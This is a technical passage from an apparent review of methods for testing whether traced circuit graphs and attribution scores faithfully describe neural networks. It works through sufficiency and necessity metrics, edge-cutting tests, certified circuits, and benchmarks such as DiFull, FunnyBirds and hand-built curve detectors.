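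score of a set of features = (output with only that set kept − output with everything replaced) ÷ (output of the intact network − output with everything replaced)

Suppose the logit for "tow truck" is 12 in the intact network, 2 when every feature is set to its replacement value, and 10 when only the graph's features are kept. The graph's sufficiency is (10 − 2) ÷ (12 − 2) = 0.8. If the logit is 3 when only the graph's features are replaced, the rest of the network scores 0.1, so removing the graph eliminates 90% of the behaviour.

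The small example network shows why both tests are needed. A graph containing only the wheel, a1, is necessary but not sufficient for the AND feature b, and sufficient but not necessary for the OR feature c. Removing and restoring single inputs likewise gave opposite results for the two features.

Neither test penalises a graph for containing too much. Adding the road, a3, to a correct graph of a1 and a2 leaves both scores at 1, as does including the whole network. Researchers therefore also report graph size or compare graphs of the same size.

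### Random graphs and harder comparisons

The vision-transformer study used sparse autoencoders to split each layer's activations into features and traced graphs for 1,500 ImageNet images. It averaged each score over graphs of many sizes. The table gives the results for a transformer trained on labelled images. The next subsections explain the last column.

| How the features were chosen | Sufficiency | Behaviour lost on removal | Fall in later features |
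|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 30.2% | 78.1% | 35.6% |
| By total influence, with ordinary gradients | 64.9% | 94.2% | 46.9% |
| By Rajaram and colleagues' method | 56.3% | 92.5% | 57.2% |
| By edges to features already chosen, with corrected gradients | 94.1% | 99.6% | 54.5% |

Removing random features eliminated 78.1% of the behaviour, so a necessity score above 90% is less impressive than it seems. When the researchers used the transformer's raw neurons instead of autoencoder features, one selection method scored 95.2% for necessity but only 23.0% for sufficiency, slightly below the 24.9% for random neurons.

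*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compared each of 75 circuits from language models with 100 random sets of the same number of connections. Every circuit outperformed all 100 of its random sets. A circuit no better than random would have a 1 in 101 chance of doing this.

A circuit can still easily outperform a random set of connections, because random connections rarely link into a chain. In the largest model tested, the circuits contained 2.8% of the connections on average. A random set of that size contains all three connections in a given chain about once in 46,000 draws.

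A harder test compares the features in a traced graph with those a simpler method would choose. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) did this in *DifFRACT* with FLUX.1[schnell], a text-to-image model that tends to draw stop signs in red even when the prompt asks for a white one. They suppressed the feature for red together with three others, which they took either from a traced graph or from the features that tended to be active at the same time as the red one.

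| Features suppressed | Requested colour appears | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 0.8% |
| Red feature only | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| Red feature and three that are active with it | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| Red feature and three from the graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

The graph's advantage over simple co-activation in producing the right colour was not statistically significant, but the graph did less damage to the objects. In two other image generators, its advantage was clearer in both respects. If the graph had been compared only with suppressing the red feature alone, the traced connections would have appeared to explain the whole improvement, even though features that merely occur together could produce most of it.

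### How a graph can pass with the wrong connections

Most tests of convolutional networks, including those by Kwon et al. and Rajaram et al., keep or remove whole channels, so their scores don't depend on how the edges are drawn. Testing the edges requires cutting connections individually. Žukowska et al. do this in vision transformers. They pair each image with a copy in which software has removed the object and filled the gap with plausible background. Connections in the graph carry the signal from the original image, and all others carry the signal from the copy. If the network still recognises the object, the connections in the graph must be enough to transmit the evidence for it.

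This works in a transformer because its components add their outputs to a shared running total, so each contribution can be swapped separately. A convolution has the same property before the ReLU, since each earlier channel adds its own term to the sum. The test can therefore split a layer's weights into two groups:

later sum = bias + listed weights × activations in the current run + other weights × activations from the altered image

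This takes about twice the computation of an ordinary convolution, which is affordable for most image classifiers.

A test that cuts connections can still miss errors if it measures only the final output. A graph may contain enough correct connections to reproduce the class score, along with many that contribute nothing. It may also omit one connection that raises the score and another that lowers it by the same amount. Researchers therefore also need to measure how cutting connections changes the features in intermediate layers.

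### Measuring the fall in later features

The vision-transformer study includes a measure of this kind, which it calls causality. The researchers switch off all of a graph's features in one layer and record how far the graph's features in a later layer fall:

fall in later features = average of (drop in activation ÷ original activation)

If one later feature drops from 4 to 1 and another from 2 to 1.5, they fall by 75% and 25%, and the score is the average, 50%. The researchers then average this score over the graph's layers.

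The study's final method scored 54.5%, compared with 35.6% for random features. Rajaram and colleagues' method scored slightly higher, at 57.2%, but its sufficiency was far lower (56.3% against 94.1%). The study's explanation is that their method looks for strong effects on the following layers and ignores the final output. This seems plausible, and it shows that features can strongly affect one another without accounting for the network's answer. The comparison is weak evidence of how well Rajaram and colleagues' method works in convolutional networks, because the study's researchers had to write their own version and applied it to a transformer.

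The measure works on convolutional networks without modification. It requires activations that are never negative, and a ReLU ensures this for every channel.

The main weakness of switching off a whole layer of the graph at once is that it can't test individual edges. Suppose a graph for b wrongly lists the window and the road as its inputs instead of the window and the wheel. Switching off both listed inputs still lowers b from 1 to 0, because b needs the window, so the graph gets a perfect score. Switching off only the road would leave b at 1 and reveal the mistake.

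### Comparing predicted and measured influence

For each graph, Mazur and colleagues take the 30 features that most influence the graph's other features. They remove each one in turn from the original image generator, at a single position, and record how much the other 29 change. This gives 870 ordered pairs per graph, although in any pair only the feature in the earlier layer can affect the other. They discard pairs in which both the predicted and the measured effect are practically zero.

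To get the predicted influence, they first convert each edge score into a share of the later feature's total input, ignoring signs. They then multiply the shares along each route between two features and add up the routes:

predicted influence = sum over all routes of the product of the shares along the route

For example, suppose a curve feature provides 50% of the input to a wheel feature, which provides 40% of the input to a car feature. The curve feature also provides 10% of the car feature's input through a direct edge. Its predicted influence on the car feature is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.3.

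The shares and the measured changes are in different units, so Mazur and colleagues rank the pairs by each and compare the two rankings. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the graph puts all the pairs in the measured order, and a correlation of 0 would mean that the two orders are unrelated.

| Image generator | Type of feature explained | Number of graphs | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
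| FLUX.1[schnell] | Image | 51 | 0.68 |
| FLUX.1[schnell] | Text | 35 | 0.55 |
| FLUX.1[dev] | Image | 80 | 0.62 |
| SD3.5-medium | Image | 80 | 0.58 |

This is some of the best evidence that the edges of a traced graph can describe real dependencies, because the researchers removed features from the original model rather than the simplified one used to draw the graph. However, for FLUX.1[schnell], the correlation between predicted influence and measured effect ranged from 0.32 to 0.90 across individual graphs, and pairs with similar predicted influence could differ tenfold in their measured effects. Such a graph is therefore more reliable for separating strong connections from weak ones than for ranking two edges of similar thickness.

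Some of the correlation could also come from simple regularities, such as features in neighbouring layers affecting each other more than features in distant layers. A prediction based only on the distance between layers would be a useful baseline.

The test ignores signs on both sides, so a graph that showed every inhibiting connection as an exciting one would score equally well. Mazur and colleagues separately tested one case of inhibition, a text feature that responds to the word "dog" and has negative edges to cat features. Reversing this feature on dog prompts never produced a cat in 36 attempts, and suppressing the dog features produced a cat once. Doing both turned the dog into a cat 36% of the time. This supports the negative edges, although the combined test also used different strengths of suppression.

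A graph can also show correct connections but leave out much of the explanation. In the FLUX.1[schnell] graphs, earlier features accounted on average for 84% of the input to text features but only 46% of the input to image features. Another 30% of the input to image features came from error terms, which cover what the simplified model failed to reproduce or the search didn't follow up.

The pairwise test would be easier to run on a convolutional network, which has no attention layers to simplify. Testing 30 features would take only 30 extra runs per image. Between neighbouring layers, the test would mostly confirm arithmetic, because removing a channel changes the next layer's sum before the ReLU by exactly the channel's weight times its activation. The test would be more informative across several layers, with ReLUs in between, or for features that are clusters instead of channels. The Visual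 Concept Connectome would be a good candidate, because Kowal and colleagues' correlation test averaged the edges along whole paths, so it couldn't check each edge separately.

### How much the result depends on the test

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders retested a well-known circuit that helps the language model GPT-2 complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with the right name. The circuit's discoverers had reported that it recovered 87% of the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one.

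That figure depended on how the test was run. Replacing activations with values from another sentence instead of averages lowered the score, and so did replacing them at every word instead of only at the words the circuit doesn't cover. Cutting individual connections instead of whole components raised it, in one version to a median well above 100%. A score above 100% means that the parts left out of the circuit, on balance, pushed the network away from the right answer.

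The score also depended on whether the averaging was done before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the network's preference for the right answer is 4 on one example and 1 on another, while the circuit's is 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so comparing the averages gives a score of 100%, even though the circuit matches the network on neither example. Calculating a percentage for each example first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%.

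Miller and colleagues found this problem. Their scores for individual sentences varied widely, and a few were in the tens of thousands of percent. The vision-transformer study caps its scores at 100%, which stops extreme values from dominating the average but counts an overshoot as a perfect match. Reporting the spread across images would be more informative.

They conclude that researchers can call a circuit the best one for a task only if they also specify how they test it. Even in tiny networks compiled from known programs, whether a certain connection belonged in the correct circuit depended on the replacement value. They recommend that anyone who describes a circuit as a set of connections test it by cutting connections.

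Bayat Makou and colleagues measured how much this last choice can matter. Their strict, edge-level test keeps only the connections in the circuit. Their looser, source-level test keeps every outgoing connection of any component with at least one connection in the circuit, so information can travel along connections outside the circuit.

A graph of the example network might list the edges a1→b, a1→c and a2→c but omit a2→b. The source-level test keeps a2 because it feeds c, so a2's signal also reaches b. As a result, b is correctly active and the test doesn't detect the missing edge. In the edge-level test, b receives only the wheel signal, so its sum is 2 − 3 = −1 and it stays off, which reveals the omission.

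Bayat Makou and colleagues tested five language models on copying a word from earlier in a sequence. They extracted separate circuits for words of different frequencies and tested only the connections that all the circuits shared. The accuracy of these connections was between 51% and 99% in the source-level test and between 12% and 62% in the edge-level test. The difference was 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest.

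The strict test, which cuts individual connections, doesn't always give a lower score than the looser test, which replaces whole components. In GPT-2 it gave higher scores, probably because the connections that the looser test left in place included some that push the output away from the right answer. Whichever test gives the higher score, the looser one can't show whether the listed connections are enough. Neither can tests that keep or remove whole channels in a convolutional network.

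A graph that passes the strict test may be one of many that would. When Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated the search with new examples of the same kind, the circuits in the largest model shared only 21% to 27% of their connections across three runs. Yet they performed equally well on one another's test examples, and tests of sufficiency and necessity can't distinguish them. Chen and colleagues attribute differences between repeated searches to interchangeable routes, which could also explain why these different circuits perform equally well.

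The same study gives a reason to be cautious about interpreting small differences. Connections found only for words of a certain frequency seemed to help about 2 percentage points more with those words than with others. This difference was statistically significant when the researchers used replacement values from another input, but not when they used averages, and it practically disappeared when they used zeros.

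### Certified Circuits

If using a few different photographs can change a graph, it is hard to know which version to believe. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with randomised smoothing, which repeats a procedure on randomly altered inputs and keeps the results that hardly ever change. Here, the input is the set of example images, and the procedure can be any method of finding a circuit.

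For ResNet-101, a large convolutional classifier, the search for a circuit is repeated 1,000 times on random subsets of 50 images from a class. Each repeat deletes each image with a probability of 60%, which leaves about 20. A channel stays in the final circuit only if it is selected often enough to be confident that it would appear in more than 95% of such searches. Because intermediate results are saved, the whole procedure takes about 2.4 seconds per class, compared with 1 second for a single search.

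The guarantee holds because any given image is deleted in 60% of searches, so swapping it for another can change the result in at most the other 40%. A channel that appeared in 95% of all searches must therefore still appear in at least 55%, which is a majority.

For r changes, all the changed images are deleted with a probability of 0.6 to the power r. The largest number of changes that still leaves a majority is

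r = ln(1.5 − threshold) ÷ ln(deletion probability), rounded down

With a threshold of 0.95 and a deletion probability of 0.6, this gives 1.17, which rounds down to 1. So the certificate for ResNet-101 covers adding, removing or replacing one image out of 50.

Deleting more examples makes it possible to certify a circuit against more changes to the data. In one language task, Anani and colleagues certified a circuit against 59 changes to a set of 100 prompts by deleting each prompt with 99% probability, which left each search with one prompt on average. Such a certificate favours connections that the search finds from almost any single prompt, and would tend to exclude those that matter only for some prompts.

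Anani and colleagues prove that a certified channel would still win a majority vote. They do not prove that the certified circuit stays the same, which is how they describe the guarantee. Suppose a channel appears in every search with the original images but never in a search that includes one particular new image. After that image is swapped in, the channel appears in 60% of searches. That is still a majority, but it is below the 95% threshold, so repeating the procedure would leave the channel out.

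Each circuit was tested by setting all the channels outside it to zero and measuring accuracy on images of the circuit's own class. The table gives the best accuracy over all circuit sizes, averaged over classes, along with the share of channels kept at that size.

| Test images | Full network | Ordinary circuit (channels kept) | Certified circuit (channels kept) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% (70%) | 95% (34%) |
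| ImageNet-A, photos chosen because they mislead classifiers | 7% | 60% (40%) | 94% (34%) |
| OOD-CV, objects in unusual settings | 20% | 73% (40%) | 93% (27%) |
| ImageNet-C, blurred photos | 57% | 72% (70%) | 92% (42%) |

The certified circuits are smaller and more accurate, including on kinds of images not used to find them. But they are too accurate to be faithful copies of the network. They must disagree with the full network on at least 17% of ImageNet images and at least 87% of ImageNet-A images.

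The test uses only images of each circuit's own class, so a circuit that classified every image as a crocodile would score 100% on crocodiles. Removing channels that provide evidence for other classes raises the score in the same way. Testing each circuit on images of other classes, and comparing its predictions with the network's instead of with the correct labels, would measure how closely it matches the network.

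For the class "digital watch", many of the channels that certification removes respond to hands and wrists. Anani and colleagues consider it an advantage that the circuit leaves them out. But if the network uses wrists to recognise watches, a faithful graph should include those channels.

The vision-transformer study instead removed the features for such cues from the network. A graph for "freight car" contained a feature for graffiti, and graphs for six other classes contained similar features. Without these features, the network was better at telling pictures of the real object from pictures that contain only the misleading cue, and its overall accuracy hardly changed. The network had therefore been using the cues, as the graphs indicated.

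For ResNet-101, the certificate applies only to channels. Anani and colleagues draw an edge between any two selected channels that the network connects, so the edges aren't a result of the search and the votes provide no evidence about them. Their GPT-2 experiments did certify individual connections. On three language tasks, the certified circuits had 38% to 75% fewer connections than the ordinary ones and matched their perfect accuracy.

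A graph that stays the same when the examples change isn't necessarily correct. If a search returned the same 100 channels for every set of images, all 100 would be certified. In the example network, a search for features that usually occur with b would select the road almost every time, so repeating it on random subsets would certify the road along with the wheel and the window.

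## Checking attributions against a known correct answer

Anyone with a copy of a convolutional network can read every weight and record every activation, yet researchers still disagree about how much a wheel detector contributes to a car detector. More measurements wouldn't settle this, because an explanation has to simplify the network, as Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) point out in *FunnyBirds*, and there is more than one way to simplify it. Even very small networks can be hard to explain. *AlgZoo* presents its models, which have fewer than 1,500 parameters each, as uninterpreted.

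Researchers do agree on how to attribute the sum before the ReLU. *Curve Detectors*, a detailed study of ten channels in InceptionV1, calls activation times weight a "generally agreed upon attribution method" for this step. But even in feature b of the small example network, the weights don't determine how to divide the final activation of 1 between the wheel and the window.

### Three scores for the same connections

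The table compares three of the scores worked out earlier, on the image where all three earlier features are 1.

| Score | Wheel or window to b (AND) | Wheel or window to c (OR) | Road to b or c | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 2 each | 0 each | 0 | How strongly does the later feature respond to a slight change in this one? |
| Removing one feature | 1 each | 0 each | 0 | How much activation would disappear if only this feature were missing? |
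| Shapley value | 0.5 each | 0.5 each | 0 | What is this feature's share if the shares must add up to the whole activation? |

Every number in the table is correct. Someone who wants to know whether the car detector would miss a car with its wheels covered needs the removal score. That score would mislead someone who wants to divide the credit between the wheel and the window, because each would get 100%. For c, the removal score correctly predicts that covering the wheel changes nothing, but it doesn't help explain why c is active.

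The scores differ because the two inputs interact. On an image with a wheel but no window, all three methods give the wheel a score of 1 for c and 0 for b, and the other features 0. Attributions are therefore least disputed when only one earlier feature contributes, but the interesting features in later layers are those that combine several earlier ones.

The zeros for the road are correct under all of these definitions, because the road feature appears in neither formula and no change to it can affect b or c on any image. Any method that credits the road is therefore wrong, including the log-ratio from inference graphs, which gives it 0.59 for b. The result of a fully specified intervention doesn't depend on the definition either. If we set a1 to zero on this image, b switches off. But the way a1 and a2 share the credit for b depends on the definition, so a benchmark's designers have to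 choose one before they can call any division correct.

### Photographs that can't affect the answer

The safest benchmarks therefore test whether a method assigns importance to pixels that can't affect the output. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) introduces one called DiFull. Four photographs are arranged in a two-by-two grid, and an attribution method is used to identify which pixels supported the class score of one of them. Each photograph passes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own classifier, so the other three can't affect its score. This is equivalent to setting a filter's weights to zero wherever it would overlap a neighbouring photograph. Any importance the method assigns to the other three photographs is an error.

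In an older form of the test, the whole grid passes through the network at once. The score for a dog in one corner can then depend on a dog of another breed in the opposite corner, because the two share low-level features. A heatmap that highlights both dogs may therefore be faithful but still score poorly on the test. Arya and colleagues used this kind of grid to compare networks before and after conversion.

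Rao and colleagues ran DiFull on VGG11 and ResNet-18, two standard classifiers, using photographs the network had classified with at least 99% confidence. They put photographs of the same class in the top-left and bottom-right corners to catch methods that highlight anything resembling the class. The score is the share of positive attribution that falls on the correct photograph. A perfect method scores 1, and one that spreads attribution evenly scores 0.25.

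All the gradient-based methods scored close to perfect at every layer, because the gradient for a disconnected photograph is zero. Occlusion, which covers one patch at a time and measures the change in the output, also did well, though its score dropped slightly in later layers, where a patch is more likely to overlap two photographs.

Grad-CAM did worse. This popular method multiplies each channel's activation map by a single weight, the channel's average gradient, and adds up the maps. It highlighted both copies of the repeated class, although only one could affect the score. RISE, which repeatedly covers random parts of the image, gave noisy results for about half of the grids. It tends to credit irrelevant pixels that happened to stay visible together with relevant ones.

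Traced graphs may have the same problem as Grad-CAM, because many connection scores also reduce a channel to one number per image. A single number for "wheel" doesn't show whether the channel responded to the wheel of the car in front or to one lying in the background.

A high score on DiFull is weaker evidence than a low one. Guided backpropagation was among the methods that passed, even though it had failed Sixt and colleagues' tests of whether a heatmap depends on the later layers. A method only has to multiply by the weights to assign zero importance where the weights are zero. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that DiFull can't test how a method distributes importance within the right photograph, because the correct distribution is unknown. All three rows of the table above would pass a test of this kind, since each gives the road a score of 0.

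Rao and colleagues also found that much of Grad-CAM's apparent advantage on the older grid test came from the layer where people apply it. Grad-CAM usually explains only the last part of the network, which is easier than explaining the whole. When they compared methods at the same layer, the gap between Grad-CAM and both integrated gradients and gradient times activation nearly disappeared. Connection scores should likewise be compared over the same number of layers, because tracing features across one layer is easier than tracing them across ten.

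### Cutting connections between hidden features

Rao and colleagues also applied DiFull to hidden layers by treating the first part of the network as preprocessing. This tests attributions from one layer's activations to a class, but not from one hidden feature to another.

The idea extends easily to hidden features. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023), a longer version of the work, describes the disconnection as zeroing the weights between the convolutional layers and the other photographs' classifiers. Researchers could also zero the weights from a road channel to a car channel, then check whether a method still draws an edge between the two channels.

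Gradients and ablations would automatically pass the test for features in neighbouring layers, so it would be most useful for methods that don't use the weights. An inference graph, for example, would probably keep its edge from road to car after the connection between them was cut, because roads and cars would still appear in the same photographs. For features several layers apart, researchers would have to cut every route between them, including those through other channels.

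Some links between patterns are known to be zero without any editing, because the patterns are too far apart for the receptive field to connect them. Checking every published explanatory graph for such links would take little effort.

Cutting connections may change how the network behaves, and Rao and colleagues concede that DiFull is artificial. They therefore tried a milder version called DiPart, in which the photographs can still influence one another near their borders, and got similar results.

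### Birds with removable parts

DiFull only detects importance assigned where there should be none. To check the sizes of the other scores, Hesse and colleagues created FunnyBirds, a set of synthetic images in which they can remove one part of a bird at a time. It contains 50,000 training images and 500 test images of 50 invented species. Each species has its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings, and the program that draws the birds varies the viewpoint, the lighting and the objects in the background.

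Erasing part of a photograph usually produces a picture unlike anything the network saw in training. Hesse and colleagues avoid this by including birds with missing parts in the training set. If the remaining parts fit several species, the network should give those species equal probability.

To find out how important a part is, they remove it and record how far the score for the correct species falls. They then compare the order of the five parts with the order according to the explanation:

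correctness = (1 + average rank correlation) ÷ 2

An explanation unrelated to the network would get about 0.5.

Hesse and colleagues evaluated 24 combinations of network and explanation method, and all of them were weak on correctness. They suggest that the methods may find the important areas but fail to rank them, or that a single number per part may be too simple a description of the network. BagNet had the best overall score, which combines correctness with two other qualities. It classifies small patches separately and adds up the results, a process that a heatmap can represent unusually well. Among methods that work on any network, integrated gradients did best on average. The B-cos network beat the other methods tested on the same type of network.

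The correct answers in FunnyBirds are estimates that depend on how a part's importance is defined. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that removing parts one at a time assumes a simplified model that processes each part separately, which the real network may not do. Their standard is therefore the one in the second row of the table above, and it misses interchangeable causes in the same way.

This blind spot matters because of how Hesse and colleagues chose the species. They drew 50 at random from the 4 × 3 × 4 × 9 × 6 = 2,592 possible combinations of parts, so two species rarely have four parts in common. On average, the other four parts should identify 86% of the species without the tail, and 96% without the eyes. A network that had learned the task perfectly would usually give the same answer whichever part was missing. The drops that define the correct order may then be small changes in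 confidence that the task doesn't require. This could explain some of the poor results for correctness, in addition to the two reasons that Hesse and colleagues give.

When used to check a traced graph, FunnyBirds, like other tests that change only the image, can't show which hidden features carried the information.

### Networks with a planted mechanism

The most direct way to know the correct connections is to build them into the network. Some researchers write a small program and convert it into a network's weights so they can compare a traced graph with the program. Most of these networks are transformers, including the compiled ones that Miller, Chughtai and Saunders tested. Their results still depended on the replacement value, so they needed a definition of faithfulness even though they knew the program.

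A planted mechanism can also be hard to find. *Can you reverse engineer our neural network* describes a puzzle from the trading firm Jane Street, a network of about 2,500 linear layers containing a program. The last unit has a bias of −15 and fires only if all 16 bytes of a value are correct. If each correct byte adds 1, the unit is an AND like b, with 16 inputs instead of two. Removing any one input switches it off, so each has a removal score of 1 but a Shapley value of only 1/16. One solver spent hours tracing the connections between parts of the network without finding a circuit he could read, and the correct graph would not have helped him much.

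In convolutional networks, researchers have mostly tested explanations by planting a feature in the training images for the network to rely on. Kroeger and Bindschaedler used coloured patches for cats and dogs, and Achtibat and colleagues used black borders. These experiments establish that a network relies on the patch or border, but not how that information passes through the hidden layers, because training determines the route. Researchers can therefore detect an explanation that misses the planted feature, but not one that includes it and shows the wrong connections between layers.

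### The hand-built curve detectors

The closest thing to a compiled convolutional network is the set of curve detectors that Cammarata, Goh and colleagues built by hand for *Curve Circuits* (2021). These are modeled on ten channels in mixed3b, a fairly early layer of InceptionV1. Each channel responds to curves in a different orientation, with a radius of around 60 pixels.

The researchers first worked out how the trained network detects curves. According to *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2024), a philosophical study of such explanations, they plotted the weights from earlier channels to each channel of interest and labelled the channels. They then sorted the channels of the first five convolutional layers into families with similar roles and traced the connections back to the input.

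In the resulting explanation, Gabor filters, which respond to edges at a particular angle, combine into rough line detectors. These combine into cleaner line detectors and small-curve detectors, which together form the final curve detectors. At each step, the positive weights follow the tangent of the shape being detected, so a curve detector responds to short lines aligned with the curve's direction at each point.

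Each family consists of nearly identical channels at different rotations, so understanding one curve detector is enough to understand the other nine. Rohin Shah, who summarised the work in the Alignment Newsletter, estimates that this symmetry reduces the amount to understand by a factor of about 50.

To test the explanation, one of the researchers set the weights of a blank network without looking at the original's weights. In the 2020 talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah describes a small Python program that filled in the weights for hundreds of neurons over five layers. According to Shah, the circuit has around 50,000 parameters.

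The researchers then showed both sets of detectors the same computer-drawn curves. The hand-built detectors responded roughly as the learned ones did across a range of radii and orientations. But according to Shah, the hand-built detectors weren't robust to colours and textures, whereas *Curve Detectors* found that the learned ones largely ignore both.

The hand-built detectors respond to drawn curves similarly to the learned ones, but the rest of InceptionV1 might not work with them. Testing this would require replacing the learned detectors with the hand-built ones and measuring how often the network still classifies photographs correctly. We expect the two sets of detectors to match less closely on photographs than on drawn curves, because photographs contain many colours and textures that the hand-built version handles badly.

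In the 2021 80,000 Hours interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah calls writing the weights by hand a very high standard of understanding. That seems right, and it is a much harder test than asking whether a graph looks sensible, because an explanation that left out an essential step wouldn't produce a working detector.

Rabiza concludes from this result that the explanation accurately reflects how the learned circuit is organised. The comparison alone doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because two networks can respond alike but compute their responses differently. Stronger evidence for a shared mechanism is that the original network's main weights follow the same pattern. But Olah and colleagues mention many smaller weights whose role they don't understand. Those weights may help the learned detectors handle colour and texture. If so, the explanation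 covers how the network finds a curve but not how it ignores other features of the image.

The hand-built circuit would also make a good benchmark for connection scores. Its creators know every connection and why it is there, so if a method drew an edge where the circuit has no weight, that edge would be a mistake. But the benchmark wouldn't establish how to divide the credit for a curve between two line detectors.

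Building a car detector this way would take much more work, because it is deeper in the network and cars don't come in ten rotated copies. In his 2020 talk, Olah estimated that his team understood about 3,000 of roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, with the best coverage in the early layers. The curve circuit was probably the largest that anyone had carefully understood by the time of the interview.

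### Why part labels measure plausibility

Human labels are not a reliable substitute for a known correct answer. If people have outlined the wheels and windows in a set of photographs, checking whether a graph's features fall inside the outlines measures whether the network divides up the picture as people do. If a network recognises buses mainly by the road, a faithful graph will be full of road features and will score badly. Rao and colleagues make the same objection to object outlines, since networks are known to use an object's surroundings.

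Labels can also be wrong about a single feature. Many of the photographs that most strongly activate one curve detector show clocks, so a person labelling the channel from those photographs might call it a clock detector. *Curve Detectors* examined the earlier activations responsible and found that they came from curves in the image.

Nick Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images by hand according to whether they contained a suitable curve, without seeing the channel's activations. His labels matched the strong activations well, but the channel was often weakly active on images in which he had found no curve. When the researchers plotted the contributions of the earlier channels, subtle curves appeared in many of these images. Cammarata had found them hard to spot because, after looking at hundreds of curves, he could no longer tell faint ones from afterimages.

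The researchers conclude that, at least in these cases, the channel detects curves better than the person who labelled the images. They may be right, but they drew the plots from the earlier layer's patterns, many of which are lines and curves. That could make a faint curve look clearer than it is.

Labels are more useful when the task forces the network to use the labelled parts, as in one of the FunnyBirds tests. Hesse and colleagues know which sets of parts are enough to identify each species, so a network that is nearly always right must use at least one of these sets. They leave out any image that the network misclassifies. An explanation that covers none of the sets is therefore incomplete. If several sets are sufficient, an explanation can pass by covering any of them, even one the network didn't use.

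### Validating an ablation with the same ablation

Ablation is a weak test of a method that scores channels by setting them to zero, because it isn't surprising that the output falls when researchers set the method's highest-scoring channels to zero. Ablation does seem to avoid the problem with labels, since it measures the network directly.

In the example network, the wheel's removal scores would perfectly match the correct answer in such a test. They would still match if someone took the 0 for c as proof that the wheel has nothing to do with c, because the test checks only the scores, not how people interpret them.

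FunnyBirds has the same weakness. A method that removed each part in turn and reported the drop in the score would get full marks for correctness, because that is how Hesse and colleagues define the correct answer. The main test of Granular Concept Circuits is also partly circular, because Kwon and colleagues zeroed channels both to choose them and to validate the choice. However, they measured activations in the next layer when choosing and the class score when validating, so the validation wasn't guaranteed to succeed.

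Researchers can test whether the scores generalise by calculating them on one set of images and repeating the ablation on another. This test is enough for someone who only wants to predict what zeroing a channel will do.

To support a broader claim, the test has to differ from the score in a way that could prove the score wrong. Researchers can remove channels in groups, restore channels or change the replacement value. Either group removal or restoration would expose the mistake about c. Cheng and colleagues' comparison is also less circular than most because they calculated their scores from gradients and tested them by ablation.

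*Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026), a study of vision transformers, damages the network in a way that doesn't depend on the circuit. It prunes the network by deleting the weights that a general rule rates as least important, which lowers the probability of the correct class. It then restores some of the deleted weights and measures how much of the lost probability this recovers.

The experiment compares weights from the class's own circuit with equal numbers of weights from other classes' circuits and from random sets of nodes. Another control uses weights outside the circuit, matched to the circuit's weights by layer and pruning score. Without this control, a circuit might do well only because it contains weights that would matter regardless of the circuit. The same experiment would work on a convolutional network, where single weights are just as easy to delete and restore.

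### Different graphs that pass the same tests

Even when a test isn't circular, several different graphs may pass it. On the image where all three earlier features are 1, a graph containing only the wheel reproduces c exactly, and so does a graph containing only the window, though the two graphs share no edges. Each graph is right about the connection it includes, but it would be wrong to treat that connection as the only one. The natural response is to report the alternatives together, as "wheel or window".

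Graphs can also differ because they use different features. Let s be the sum of a1 and a2, which is a direction across two channels and therefore a legitimate feature. The formulas then become

b = ReLU(2s − 3)

c = ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1)

A graph with s as its only earlier feature explains both b and c on every image, and so does a graph with separate nodes for the wheel and the window. In the first graph, there is no credit to divide. Removing s lowers b and c by 1 each, which matches its Shapley value of 1 for both. However, this graph doesn't distinguish wheels from windows.

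This happens in trained networks too. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) re-examines the curve detectors of InceptionV1, where the correct answer is supposedly known. Individual channels each respond to a narrow range of orientations, as do the features of a sparse autoencoder. The paper's method groups directions into blocks, and a single block covers every orientation. The researchers regard the channels and the autoencoder features as a fractured view of one underlying pattern.

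The ten curve detectors could be ten nodes in a graph or one node with an adjustable angle. The single node better summarizes what the layer represents, but ten nodes are more useful to someone who wants to edit the network, because the weights connect channels. Both graphs can be correct, as long as it is clear what the nodes are. A comparison of two methods should therefore use the same features for both. Otherwise, a difference in nodes can look like a disagreement about connections.

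Graphs may also differ because they describe different images. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) deletes as much of a network as possible while preserving one filter's activations on chosen images. One filter in the paper responds to both terriers and metal cylinders, and pruning for each kind of image produced a separate circuit.

To check that the difference between the terrier circuit and the cylinder circuit wasn't an accident of the search, the researchers mixed the two kinds of image, split them at random into halves and extracted a circuit for each half. These two circuits largely overlapped, so the original difference reflects what the filter was responding to rather than which photographs were in the sample.

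The same control is useful whenever two graphs differ. If graphs for two classes differ no more than graphs from two random halves of one class, the difference can't be attributed to the classes.
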